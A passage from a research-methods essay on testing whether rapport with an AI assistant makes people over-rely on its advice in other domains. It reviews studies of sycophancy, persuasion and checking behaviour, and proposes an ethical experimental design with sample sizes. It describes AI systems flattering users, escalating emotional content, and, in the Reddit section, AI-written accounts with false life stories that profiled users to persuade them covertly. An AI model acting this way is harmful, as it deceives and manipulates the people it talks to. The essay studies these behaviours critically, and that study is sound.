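*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same pattern for a feature that the experimenters controlled. Some participants saw only an AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw the AI's separate assessment of each type of data. The extra detail raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. If rapport worked like this, it would make Ruth more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice.

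*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used an AI that was always right. That suited a study of how people react when an AI sometimes declines to advise, but an AI that is always right would hide this effect in a transfer experiment.

Recording people's own answers first, as Tsuchiya and Baba did, creates a small risk for a transfer experiment. People who expect help from an assistant they like may put less effort into their first answer. They would then disagree with good advice more often, and those disagreements would no longer be comparable between groups. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how accurate the first answers were and by comparing final decisions across all the advice, as well as in the cases of disagreement.

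### Comparing people with themselves

Some people take advice much more readily than others, which makes a modest difference between groups hard to see. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reduced this problem by testing every participant in every condition. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund or working out a tax bill. For each decision, they first recorded which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions without help, another third after chatting with an ordinary AI, and the rest after chatting with a more sycophantic one.

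Even the ordinary AI mostly raised considerations that supported the user's existing leaning (62% on average). Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than they did without a chat. The more sycophantic AI had no detectable effect compared with no chat. In tasks with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary AI.

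This finding depended on the decisions people made without help. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only the two AIs, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left people further apart, and could easily have concluded that AI advice polarises people. In a transfer experiment, a few decisions made without advice would similarly show whether a familiar assistant leaves people better or worse off than deciding alone.

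An experimenter can't remove someone's rapport with an assistant between tasks, so the rapport-building and neutral versions of the first stage need different participants. But in the second stage, each participant could get some advice from the familiar assistant and some from an unfamiliar one. Participants' general readiness to follow advice would then largely cancel out of the comparison.

People who meet both assistants may guess what the experiment is about or judge one assistant against the other. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this kind of problem by checking whether the effect changed over the course of the tasks. It was 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, not a significant difference. An experimenter testing transfer could also analyse each person's first piece of advice separately, since nobody has met the second assistant yet.

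### Decisions that cost something

Following advice is one way to rely on an assistant. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people compared three chatbots' replies to everyday dilemmas and then considered new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job applicants. For each task they could pick a chatbot or refuse all three. They refused 12% of the time when the chatbot would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The comparison between advising and acting is the strongest because people considered the same six tasks both ways, whereas the drafting questions used different situations.

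When choosing a chatbot to ask about a dilemma, people most often picked one that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. For the new tasks, their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards a chatbot that shared both their values and their decision. So the assistant people prefer to consult may not be the one they would trust with a task. These choices were all hypothetical, and no chatbot contacted anyone or rejected an applicant. A transfer experiment could offer the same options for a real decision, letting participants ask the assistant about an investment, have it fill in the form, or have it submit the form and invest a small part of their bonus.

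Giving up money is a stronger sign of influence than saying one would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21.3p more on average than people who chatted about an unrelated subject. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6p. Like the charity choice in the month-long trial, the donation measures compliance but not overreliance.

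These researchers also tested how long persuasion lasts. In their experiments on political opinions, talking to an AI shifted people's views by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, but by 1.9 points when the same people answered again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

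But nobody got their original donation back. If Ruth moves her pension on the assistant's advice, her savings stay in the new fund even if she would decide differently a few months later. For a decision like hers, researchers should measure acceptance straight away. Giving people fresh advice a few months later would instead test whether the first stage had made them more willing to follow the assistant in general.

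Follow-up surveys can cover decisions people make outside an experiment, but they rely on self-reports. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Some of them may have planned to do so anyway. The advice also came from the assistant in its original role, as in the month-long trial.

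### Ways to measure checking

Ruth accepted the pension advice without asking anyone else. The lack of checking may matter more than the acceptance, because a quick call could have exposed bad advice. McAllister predicted that fondness alone doesn't make people monitor their colleagues less, and measuring checking directly would also test whether this holds for assistants.

The simplest way to measure whether people check advice is to count the sources they open. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants used several AI systems that cited references. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Participants were still highly satisfied, and often agreed with an answer without looking at the evidence for it.

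Counting only clicks on an assistant's links misses any checking people do elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record every web address that 199 participants visited while answering six factual questions. A warm or neutral chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some participants always checked the answers and others never did. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to existing attitudes, such as how much people already trusted chatbots. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral.

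That is the most direct evidence so far that a warm manner can increase overreliance, although it comes from one session in one role. If many people check everything or nothing, a few weeks of rapport can affect only the people in between. Asking about checking habits before the first stage would let an experimenter adjust for them. Even a browser extension will miss some checking, such as a phone call to a pensions helpline or a search on another device.

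People can check an AI's answers less without accepting them more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and measured their web searches and use of links. Showing how uncertain the AI was about each step in its reasoning reduced outside checking but did not make people agree with the AI more. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement. A transfer experiment should therefore record checking and acceptance separately.

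Asking people how much they would pay to check advice gives a finer measure than recording whether they click to check it. Conlon and Schwardmann used a similar method in one of their tasks. Participants guessed a coin toss, earning $3 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, and stated the most they would pay for a hint that was right 60% of the time. The hint raised their chance of earning the extra $2 from 50% to 60%, so it was worth 20 cents on average. In a transfer experiment, people could state the most they would pay to see the correct answer before deciding whether to accept the assistant's advice. If rapport makes them doubt the advice less, they should offer less.

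Experimenters could also let people ask for a second opinion. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, while those who searched the web did not. However, people who think of asking another AI may simply be more skilled. Tsuchiya and Baba randomly varied the number of AIs and found that average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one to 73.7% with three, and was no higher with five. In a transfer experiment, the second opinion should come from a source with different weaknesses, because asking the familiar assistant whether it is sure is a weak check.

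The time people take to accept advice is easy to record but harder to interpret, since a slow participant may be thinking, reading or distracted. It is more useful to vary this time than to measure it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 science questions with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each one. When someone's trust was above 8 out of 10, making them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced their mistakes about when to follow it. Forced waits are unsuitable for measuring natural hesitation, because they hide differences between people who would have accepted at once and people who would have paused.

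Planting errors in an assistant's answers tests whether people's checking catches them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the experimenters inserted plausible false statements into a chatbot's answers, looked for their influence in the work participants handed in, and logged what participants did along the way. The log helps because a false statement may be missing from the final work because the participant spotted it, or because they left out the whole paragraph to save space. Asking participants to mark anything they think is wrong would separate these cases, but it would also prompt them to look for errors, so it should come after the main decision.

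### How much checking is enough

Checking costs time and sometimes money, so people shouldn't check everything. It pays when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a participant earns £1 for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one, and can pay 10p to see the correct answer. The check is worth buying if the advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

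A good track record can bring the chance of an error below that. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every level of accuracy is equally likely. After five correct answers in a row, Bayes' rule puts the chance of an error next time at 1 in 7, and they should pay to check. After nine, it is 1 in 11, and they should not. This person would be right to stop checking halfway through the experiment.

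Whether Ruth should check a recommendation depends on the stakes as well as the assistant's track record. Suppose calling a helpline takes £10 worth of her time and has an 80% chance of revealing a bad recommendation that would cost her £2,000. She should call unless the chance of an error is below about 0.6%, so she should check even an assistant that is right 99 times in 100. If she is following a recipe with £5 of ingredients, and looking it up elsewhere takes 50p worth of time with the same chance of revealing a mistake, she should check only if the chance of an error is above 12.5%. A habit of not checking may therefore be sensible for recipes but expensive if she carries it over to pensions.

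By this standard, low rates of checking in an experiment aren't always a sign of poor judgement. Yazan and colleagues paid participants 10p for each question they answered, whether or not the answer was correct, so checking took time and earned them nothing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. In experiments where they received advice, incentives improved their accuracy by making them more willing to override it.

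In a transfer experiment, the rapport and neutral groups should see the same track record and face the same costs, so that checking is worthwhile in the same trials for both. Suppose checking is worthwhile in half the trials, and the neutral group checks in 60% of those trials and 40% of the rest. If rapport changes those figures to 60% and 20%, it has reduced unnecessary checking. If it changes them to 40% and 40%, people are skipping checks they need, even though the overall rate of checking is the same as in the first case. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only if they vary the stakes or the cost of checking, and tell participants what both are.

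### Why trust ratings can't replace behaviour

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is much easier than measuring whether they follow or check its advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants read financial scenarios and rated, on seven-point scales, how much they would trust and rely on the advice, but they did not have to move any money.

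The link between ratings and behaviour is often weak. Tsuchiya and Baba correlated answers to two questions, about pressure from the AI and about its intelligence, with how often people switched to its advice. Across nine groups, only three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed moderate correlations, but a rating that needs large samples to show any link with behaviour is a poor substitute for measuring the behaviour directly.

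Ratings are also a poor measure of whether people have noticed that advice is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. In the fundraising experiment, people rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. The researchers suggest this may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The same feeling could affect any rating that people give after they have decided, including the trust scale in the flood barrier experiment.

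The best evidence for trust ratings comes from Srinivasan and Thomason. They asked people to rate their trust after every question, then recorded whether those who disagreed with the AI on the next question switched to its answer. People switched more often when their trust was higher, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. In another version, medical doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

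These correlations look stronger than they are because the researchers averaged behaviour at each level of trust before calculating them. If every extra point of trust made people only two percentage points more likely to switch, the averages would still lie on a straight line and give a correlation close to 1, but the rating would be almost useless for predicting a single decision. People also rated how helpful the AI was at a specific task, moments before doing that task again. Whether Ruth trusts her assistant after six weeks of talking about her break-up is a vaguer question, and her answer might have little to do with pensions.

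### Leaving room for a difference

Even a good behavioural measure can't reveal differences between conditions if almost everyone does the same thing. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room and then staged a fire emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide them badly. The experiment showed that people can be alarmingly compliant, but because everyone followed, it could not show whether the robot's earlier behaviour made any difference.

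Several of the measures above have a similar ceiling. When three AIs agreed about someone's income, 97% of final answers matched theirs, so rapport could have raised agreement by at most three points. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people were willing to consult a chatbot 88% of the time but to let one act for them only 62% of the time, so willingness to let a chatbot act had far more room to increase.

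Yes-or-no choices are particularly prone to this, because advice can only leave someone who already leans towards yes where they are or push them towards no. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in three such tasks with ratings of certainty, their estimate of how much the ordinary AI made people's answers converge fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. The yes-or-no format had probably inflated the original estimate.

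Checking has the opposite problem, because its rate may start too low to fall much. If people click on only 12% of references, rapport can't lower that rate by more than 12 percentage points, and an experiment would need a very large sample to detect a realistic drop. A pilot with the neutral group can help researchers set the difficulty of the advice and how easy it is to check, so that people accept some but not all of the unsound advice and check often enough for a drop to be detectable.

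## Ethical limits on building rapport and then testing it

The most realistic test of cross-role trust transfer would put participants through what happened to Ruth. Researchers would let people grow attached to an assistant for weeks without saying why, then have it recommend a bad pension fund and count how many moved their savings. Some participants would lose money because they trusted an assistant that the researchers had set up to mislead them. Safeguards against this reduce the experiment's realism, but some reduce it much less than others.

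### Covert persuasion on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask Reddit users for consent because they wanted their experiment to be realistic. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Within two weeks, Reddit users could no longer see posts from 21 of the 34 original accounts, but the other 13 stayed active. The accounts posted about 1,700 comments before the forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025.

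Some accounts had false life stories, including one of a rape victim and one of a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers also had a language model infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the AI could tailor its replies.

The researchers argued that earlier persuasion experiments took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants. They said that people who have consented can't show how they would behave if they didn't know someone was trying to persuade them, as a real manipulator's targets wouldn't. They also said they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Their point about artificial settings applies to trust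 transfer too, because someone who knows that a study tests whether friendly chatbots can mislead people will read pension advice more suspiciously than Ruth did.

The moderators said they would have refused permission for the study. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler disputes that the study was low-risk, and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are arguing with people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers need before studying its pupils. She thinks that having an AI pose as a trauma therapist was probably enough on its own to rule out calling the study low-risk.

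The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. In a reply quoted by the moderators, the university called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also gave the study's leader a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and its committee would review such studies more strictly.

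PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the experiment's main result, that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The experiment was not published, so that figure has not been peer reviewed. It is also hard to interpret because the accounts combined AI-written arguments with profiles of the people they replied to and invented biographies.

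### How much secrecy the question needs

People can agree to take part in a study without knowing its hypothesis. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist quoted by Ho, accepts that deception can be justified when research has high social value, but describes informed consent as a cornerstone of ethical research. Researchers running a transfer experiment have to hide their interest in rapport until the end, but they can tell participants from the start that they are in an experiment and that the assistant is an AI.

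An AI can influence participants even when they have been told they are talking to one. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers told participants this in advance, yet the chatbots shifted opposition supporters' views by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.

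This partly supports the Zurich researchers, since it suggests that an artificial setting can produce very different results from everyday use. But the open conversation had the larger effect, so finding an effect doesn't require secrecy. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because the hidden chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about it. A transfer experiment that gives everyone pension advice could overstate everyday influence in the same way, since many people who confide in an assistant may never ask it about pensions.

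### Safeguards in two trials with consent

A review process at the UK AI Security Institute and an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute approved Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warmer and colder assistants. All participants were adults and gave informed consent. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants received educational resources each week and a full explanation at the end, with advice on relationships with AI. Of those who took part, 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

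A study can receive few complaints and still affect many participants. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the assistant more while liking it less. In a rapport group of 500, that would be about 22 additional people. The estimate includes anyone whose wanting rose and liking fell, even slightly, so these people would not necessarily have a clinical problem. But the researchers would have caused the difference, and a transfer experiment offers participants no benefit that clearly outweighs it. In the trial, a month with relationship-seeking assistants did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

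Before their five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people. When the researchers read the conversations, they found cases where the model had escalated the emotional content. They changed the instructions for every version of the chatbot, then ran internal pilots to check that the change had worked. An internal ethics board reviewed the study.

Akbulut and colleagues presented the long opening survey as an eligibility check without disclosing that, for a third of the participants, it also supplied the profile that the chatbot used. They led people to believe that part of their bonus depended on the paperclip task. Afterwards they explained the study's purpose to everyone, including people who had dropped out partway, and told them which version they had used. Participants could then have their survey answers, conversations and ratings permanently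 deleted.

### Ending the relationship

At the end of the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% chose to do it. They had also reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left immediately (65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9).

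The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, although that comparison wasn't randomised. Politeness may explain some of the goodbyes, since people with the coldest assistant also said goodbye unusually often. At that setting, 15.8% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. A formal reply to a farewell may feel like a snub, which is another reason to use a mildly formal assistant for neutral contact instead of the coldest one.

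Researchers should tell people at the start of a transfer experiment when the conversations will end, and offer everyone a goodbye. The second stage should come before that goodbye, because a bad farewell could change how people treat the advice. The approaching end may still affect the result. In the month-long trial, sadness about parting rose most in the last week, whereas Ruth expected to keep using her assistant. Researchers could reduce this difference by giving the advice a few days before the conversations stop, but they would then have to explain any planted errors while people were still using the assistant.

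At a minimum, the final explanation should also tell participants that researchers adjusted the assistant to express emotions and claim experiences of its own, because they may leave believing more strongly that AI is actually conscious. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, people with relationship-seeking assistants held this belief more strongly by about 5 points out of 100, but found no detectable difference after a single session.

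### Consent without the whole explanation

A consent form for a transfer experiment could say that participants will discuss personal topics with AI assistants, later make decisions with an assistant's help, and learn the full purpose at the end. It also has to mention errors. "AI can make mistakes" is true, but wouldn't lead participants to expect errors planted by the researchers. "Some of the advice may be wrong on purpose" is franker, but would probably make participants check the advice more.

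A frank warning could hide transfer by making participants check the advice more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 36% of the rapport group and 28% of the neutral group would accept unsound advice without a warning. If the warning cuts those figures to 12% and 10%, the effect shrinks from 8 percentage points to 2. The researchers might conclude that rapport has little effect, when the warning had left little overreliance for rapport to increase.

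A vaguer notice might preserve the effect but protect people less. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) cites evidence that standard disclaimers often do little in real use. A reasonable compromise is to use the franker sentence when people sign up and not repeat it just before the advice. A pilot could randomly assign the two wordings to measure how much more people check the advice after reading the franker one. If the difference is small, researchers have no good reason to use the vaguer wording.

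Researchers can also avoid lies that the design doesn't need. If participants read that advice comes from the assistant they know, that assistant can deliver the scripted text. If they read that two assistants use the same underlying model, that should be true. Researchers have to correct every false statement later, and participants who discover one may doubt the others.

### Bad advice that does little damage

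The experiment should never involve Ruth's own pension. Participants could invest a bonus in invented funds, and the documents they receive would contain the flaw. In a medical version, they could advise an imaginary patient about an invented drug. Anyone who remembered the false claim but missed the correction would then have no real fund or drug to apply it to. However, participants know nothing about an invented fund beforehand, so they may depend on the assistant more than they would with a familiar fund.

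Small stakes also weaken the reason to check. Ruth's helpline call would have cost £10, or 0.5% of the £2,000 at risk. If a participant can lose only £2 of a bonus, a check costing the same proportion would be 1p, which is three seconds' pay at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid. A check that takes one click would therefore keep the trade-off roughly the same. But participants wouldn't feel the worry of risking £2,000, so they may still check less than they would with their own savings.

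Researchers can refund what participants lose to planted errors, but participants must believe beforehand that the money is at risk. Paying everyone the full bonus, as Akbulut and colleagues did, removes the financial harm, but people who join many studies may learn to expect it and take the next bonus less seriously.

### Who should take part, and when to stop

Kirk and colleagues excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks before random assignment. Akbulut and colleagues excluded 82 people whose survey answers were too sparse or too uniform to be useful. These exclusions protected data quality but did not protect vulnerable people. Kirk and colleagues note that their findings come from the general population, while reports of mental health crises suggest that AI can harm some users more seriously.

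A transfer experiment should exclude people in crisis before random assignment so that the groups remain comparable. This may remove some of the people most prone to transfer. Suppose rapport would raise acceptance of bad advice by 20 points among the 10% of people excluded and by 4 points among everyone else. The study would then measure an effect of 4 points, when the true average is 5.6. This invented example shows why excluding everyone who is lonely would be too broad. Researchers should report who was excluded when they publish the result.

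People also need protection once the conversations begin. Participants in the month-long trial used the "Report Harm" button only for technical problems. Perhaps nothing harmful happened, but a person who has grown fond of an assistant may not want to report it. Akbulut and colleagues found their problem by reading conversations, so a transfer experiment should have someone read its conversations throughout. Participants have to know about this, and some may confide less as a result. This effect may be tolerable, since people in the month-long trial knew they were in a study and still rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average.

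Researchers should set the stopping rules before the first conversation. They could withdraw any participant who shows signs of serious distress and put them in touch with support, and pause the whole study if distress in one group rises by more than an agreed amount. Someone outside the team could monitor the distress scores without seeing how much advice participants accept, so that those results can't influence the decision to stop. Stopping early would still leave fewer participants and a less precise estimate.

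### Correcting the advice before people leave

If researchers correct each bad recommendation as soon as a participant accepts it, the participant learns that the assistant makes mistakes and treats the next recommendation differently. Participants could instead make all their decisions in one sitting and see every correction before they leave. Anyone who quits partway should receive the corrections automatically. With this design, researchers can't find out whether people would have acted on the bad advice weeks later, but learning that doesn't justify leaving them misinformed for so long.

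Participants' right to delete their data can bias the result. Suppose 36 of 100 people in the rapport group and 28 of 100 in the neutral group accept unsound advice. After the explanation, 12 of those 36 feel betrayed by an assistant they liked and ask for deletion, compared with 4 of the 28. The acceptance rates are now 24 of 88 (27%) in the rapport group and 24 of 96 (25%) in the neutral group, so the difference has fallen from 8 percentage points to about 2. Researchers should keep the right to deletion but report how many people in each group used it, and show how much the result would change if all of those people, or none of them, had accepted the advice.

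### Could simulations or logs replace participants?

A simulated user cannot lose savings or grow attached to anyone. Anthis and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 conversations between users and chatbots. The chatbots showed various companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond. Human raters then judged the conversations, with 628 raters in one study and 3,646 across four countries in another. Companionship behaviours made the raters like and trust the chatbots less.

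In the month-long trial, people who talked to relationship-seeking assistants liked them more. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different behaviours. Reading a conversation is also different from having one. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were third parties and that simulated conversations may not match real ones. The raters also had no advice to follow or reject.

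Language models can also stand in for the person receiving advice. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues had pairs of AI agents chat for three turns or gave them a ready-made friendly history, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. Every method of building trust made the agents easier to persuade, even with the same arguments, which looks much like trust transfer. But the correlation between agents' answers to a trust questionnaire and their behavior ranged from weak to strongly negative, and friendly talk changed those answers more in some models than in others.

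Such an experiment doesn't show which model, if any, behaves like Ruth. A model produces its next answer from text that includes the friendly chat, so the chat can change the answer without any feeling of closeness. Buyl and colleagues don't claim that the models trust each other in a psychological sense. Simulations are better suited to testing the assistant. Simulated users could have a thousand conversations with it before any participant talks to it, and these might reveal the kind of emotional escalation that Akbulut and colleagues found in their pilot.

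Researchers can study logs of real conversations without manipulating users. The moderators of r/changemyview made this contrast when they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. But logs lack random assignment, so researchers can't tell from them whether confiding made people more willing to follow advice. A log of Ruth's conversations also wouldn't record that she later moved her pension.

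Anthis and colleagues say that outside researchers usually can't use companies' systems for analysing chats, and that public collections contain few companionship conversations. Profiling people from what they have written also carries privacy risks. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users in the Zurich experiment. With proper permission, researchers could still use chat logs to measure how often people who confide in an assistant also ask it about money or health. If few do, the risks of an experiment would be harder to justify.

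## A complete design, with sample sizes

This illustrative experiment combines the most useful parts of earlier studies, but nobody has run it. Participants spend three weeks talking about personal matters with either a moderately warm assistant or a neutral one. They then solve household budgeting problems with advice from that assistant or a different one, and half of the advice is bad.

### Three weeks of conversation

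Before the conversations begin, participants fill in a questionnaire about how much they trust automation and how often they check what AI tells them. They also do a task in which wrong answers are harmless, guessing the number of beans in a dozen photographed jars with suggestions from an assistant that plays no further part in the study. How far they move towards those suggestions measures their general reliance before the first stage can change it.

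The researchers then randomly assign half the participants to the warm assistant and half to the neutral one. Everyone has a ten-minute conversation each weekday for three weeks, choosing from the same list of personal topics. One or two weeks might be enough to build rapport, but the third lets more of the novelty wear off before anyone gets financial advice.

The warm assistant uses a dose of 0.5, which people liked best in the month-long trial. For the neutral assistant, a slightly formal setting may be more stable than an unsteered model. Kirk and colleagues found that when simulated users asked an unsteered model to change its manner, it gave in about as readily as models that had only written instructions. A pilot can test whether the formal setting is more stable and whether people find the assistant unpleasant.

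Every Friday, both assistants answer the same two factual questions in the same scripted words, and participants then see the correct answers. This gives both groups equal evidence of accuracy. Neither assistant remembers earlier conversations.

### Twelve budgeting problems

On the Monday after the last conversation, the researchers randomly divide each group again. Half get advice from the assistant they know, and half from one with a different name. A notice tells everyone which assistant is advising them and that all the study's assistants run on the same model, which is true. Because the researchers make this assignment after the conversations end, it cannot have affected who dropped out of them.

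Each problem describes an invented household and two options, such as two phone contracts, one of which leaves the household with more money after a year. Participants choose an option, read the assistant's recommendation, and then make a final choice, which earns 50p if it is right. Before the final choice, they can pay to see the correct answer, for 5p in half of the problems and 30p in the others. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of being wrong would gain 15p on average from checking, before the fee, so they should pay 5p but not 30p.

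For every problem, the researchers write one sound recommendation and one unsound one that overlooks a charge in the household's documents. Each person gets six of each, and the researchers randomise both the order and which problems come with unsound advice. In the paperclip task, the bad suggestions were the same ten for everyone, so accepting a dubious item like the compass needle always counted as overreliance. Here, a problem that turns out to be ambiguous will come with sound advice for half of the participants.

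The main outcome is the share of the six unsound recommendations that a participant follows in the final choice. Participants who check early will learn that the assistant makes mistakes. If rapport discourages checking, it will also keep people from learning this, so their later errors are part of rapport's effect. Once everyone has finished, participants see all the corrections, learn the study's purpose and can say goodbye to their assistant.

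### Safeguards for the comparison

Just before the budgeting problems, participants rate how close they feel to the assistant from the first stage and how well it understands them. They also estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that it will answer a question correctly. Users of the warm assistant should report more rapport but give about the same accuracy estimates. The comparison has to be between groups because Akbulut and colleagues found that closeness and perceived competence both rose with every session, whichever assistant people used.

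A non-significant difference in perceived accuracy isn't enough, since a small study can miss a large difference. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap they can tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. A limit of five points would be reasonable, because at the rate of carry-over that Biswas and colleagues estimated, a gap of that size would add less than one percentage point to acceptance.

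If the warm group rates its assistant as more accurate despite the identical Friday answers, researchers should report the gap but not adjust for it, since rapport may have caused it. Alternatively, the warm assistant may have shown more ability in the free conversation.

Preregistration means publishing the main outcome, the comparison and the rules for excluding data before the study begins. It matters especially for a difference between differences. Uri Simonsohn, on the statistics blog Data Colada, suspects that many published findings of this kind came from researchers who split their sample in different ways until something reached significance. He also warns against the common mistake of concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. If rapport raises acceptance by 8 points for the familiar assistant and 3 for the other, each with a standard error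 of 3, only the first effect is significant. But the 5-point difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 and could easily be chance.

The analysis keeps all participants in their assigned groups, even if they skipped conversations. In the month-long trial, 79% of participants completed every session. Dropping the rest would remove about a fifth of the sample, and those people probably differ from the ones who completed every session.

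### A plan for people who leave

Some people will miss the budgeting session even though everyone gets an invitation. Researchers can reweight the people who do come. If half of the participants who distrusted AI at the start are missing, each one who remains counts twice. Kirk and colleagues checked their main results with weighting, and the results held up. Weighting only corrects for differences the researchers measured, though.

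They should therefore also calculate how unusual the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose 11% of each group is missing and the estimated transfer among the rest is 5 points. For the average across everyone to be zero, the missing people would need a transfer effect of about −40 points. An effect that large is hard to believe if the groups lost similar people. If many more people left the warm group, or left it for different reasons, a much smaller difference between those who left and those who stayed could produce the 5 points.

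The bias from unequal dropout is a bigger worry than the loss of precision. Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of a difference between differences as the sum of the four groups' variances, each divided by the group's size, so the smallest group has the most influence. But if one group lost 30% of its members and the other three lost 5%, the standard error would be only about 1% larger than if the same total dropout had been spread evenly across all four.

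### How many people it takes

The standard error follows from that sum. Suppose N people complete the study in four equal groups, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. Each group average then has a variance of 1/(N/4), or 4/N. The four variances add up to 16/N, so the standard error is the square root of that, 4/√N.

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true effect, and one in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect δ therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, as Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Setting δ equal to 2.8 × 4/√N gives

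N ≈ (11.2/δ)²

Baseline measures reduce the required N if they predict later responses. If they explain half the variance in the outcome, the study needs half as many people. Dropout increases the number of people to recruit. In the month-long trial, 89% of those who signed up completed it, so researchers who expect the same rate should divide N by 0.89. The last two columns of the table include this adjustment.

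| True effect, in standard deviations | People who must finish | The same, if baseline explains half the variance | People to recruit | People to recruit, if baseline explains half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,400 | 700 | 1,570 | 780 |
| 0.2 | 3,140 | 1,570 | 3,520 | 1,760 |
| 0.1 | 12,500 | 6,270 | 14,100 | 7,050 |

In the paperclip task, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the scale. If the budgeting scores vary as much, 0.2 standard deviations is 5 percentage points, the same as the transfer effect in the earlier invented pension figures. Each person solves several problems because, with a single yes-or-no decision, the standard deviation would be about 50 points. The same 5 points would then be only 0.1 standard deviations, and the study would need 12,500 people.

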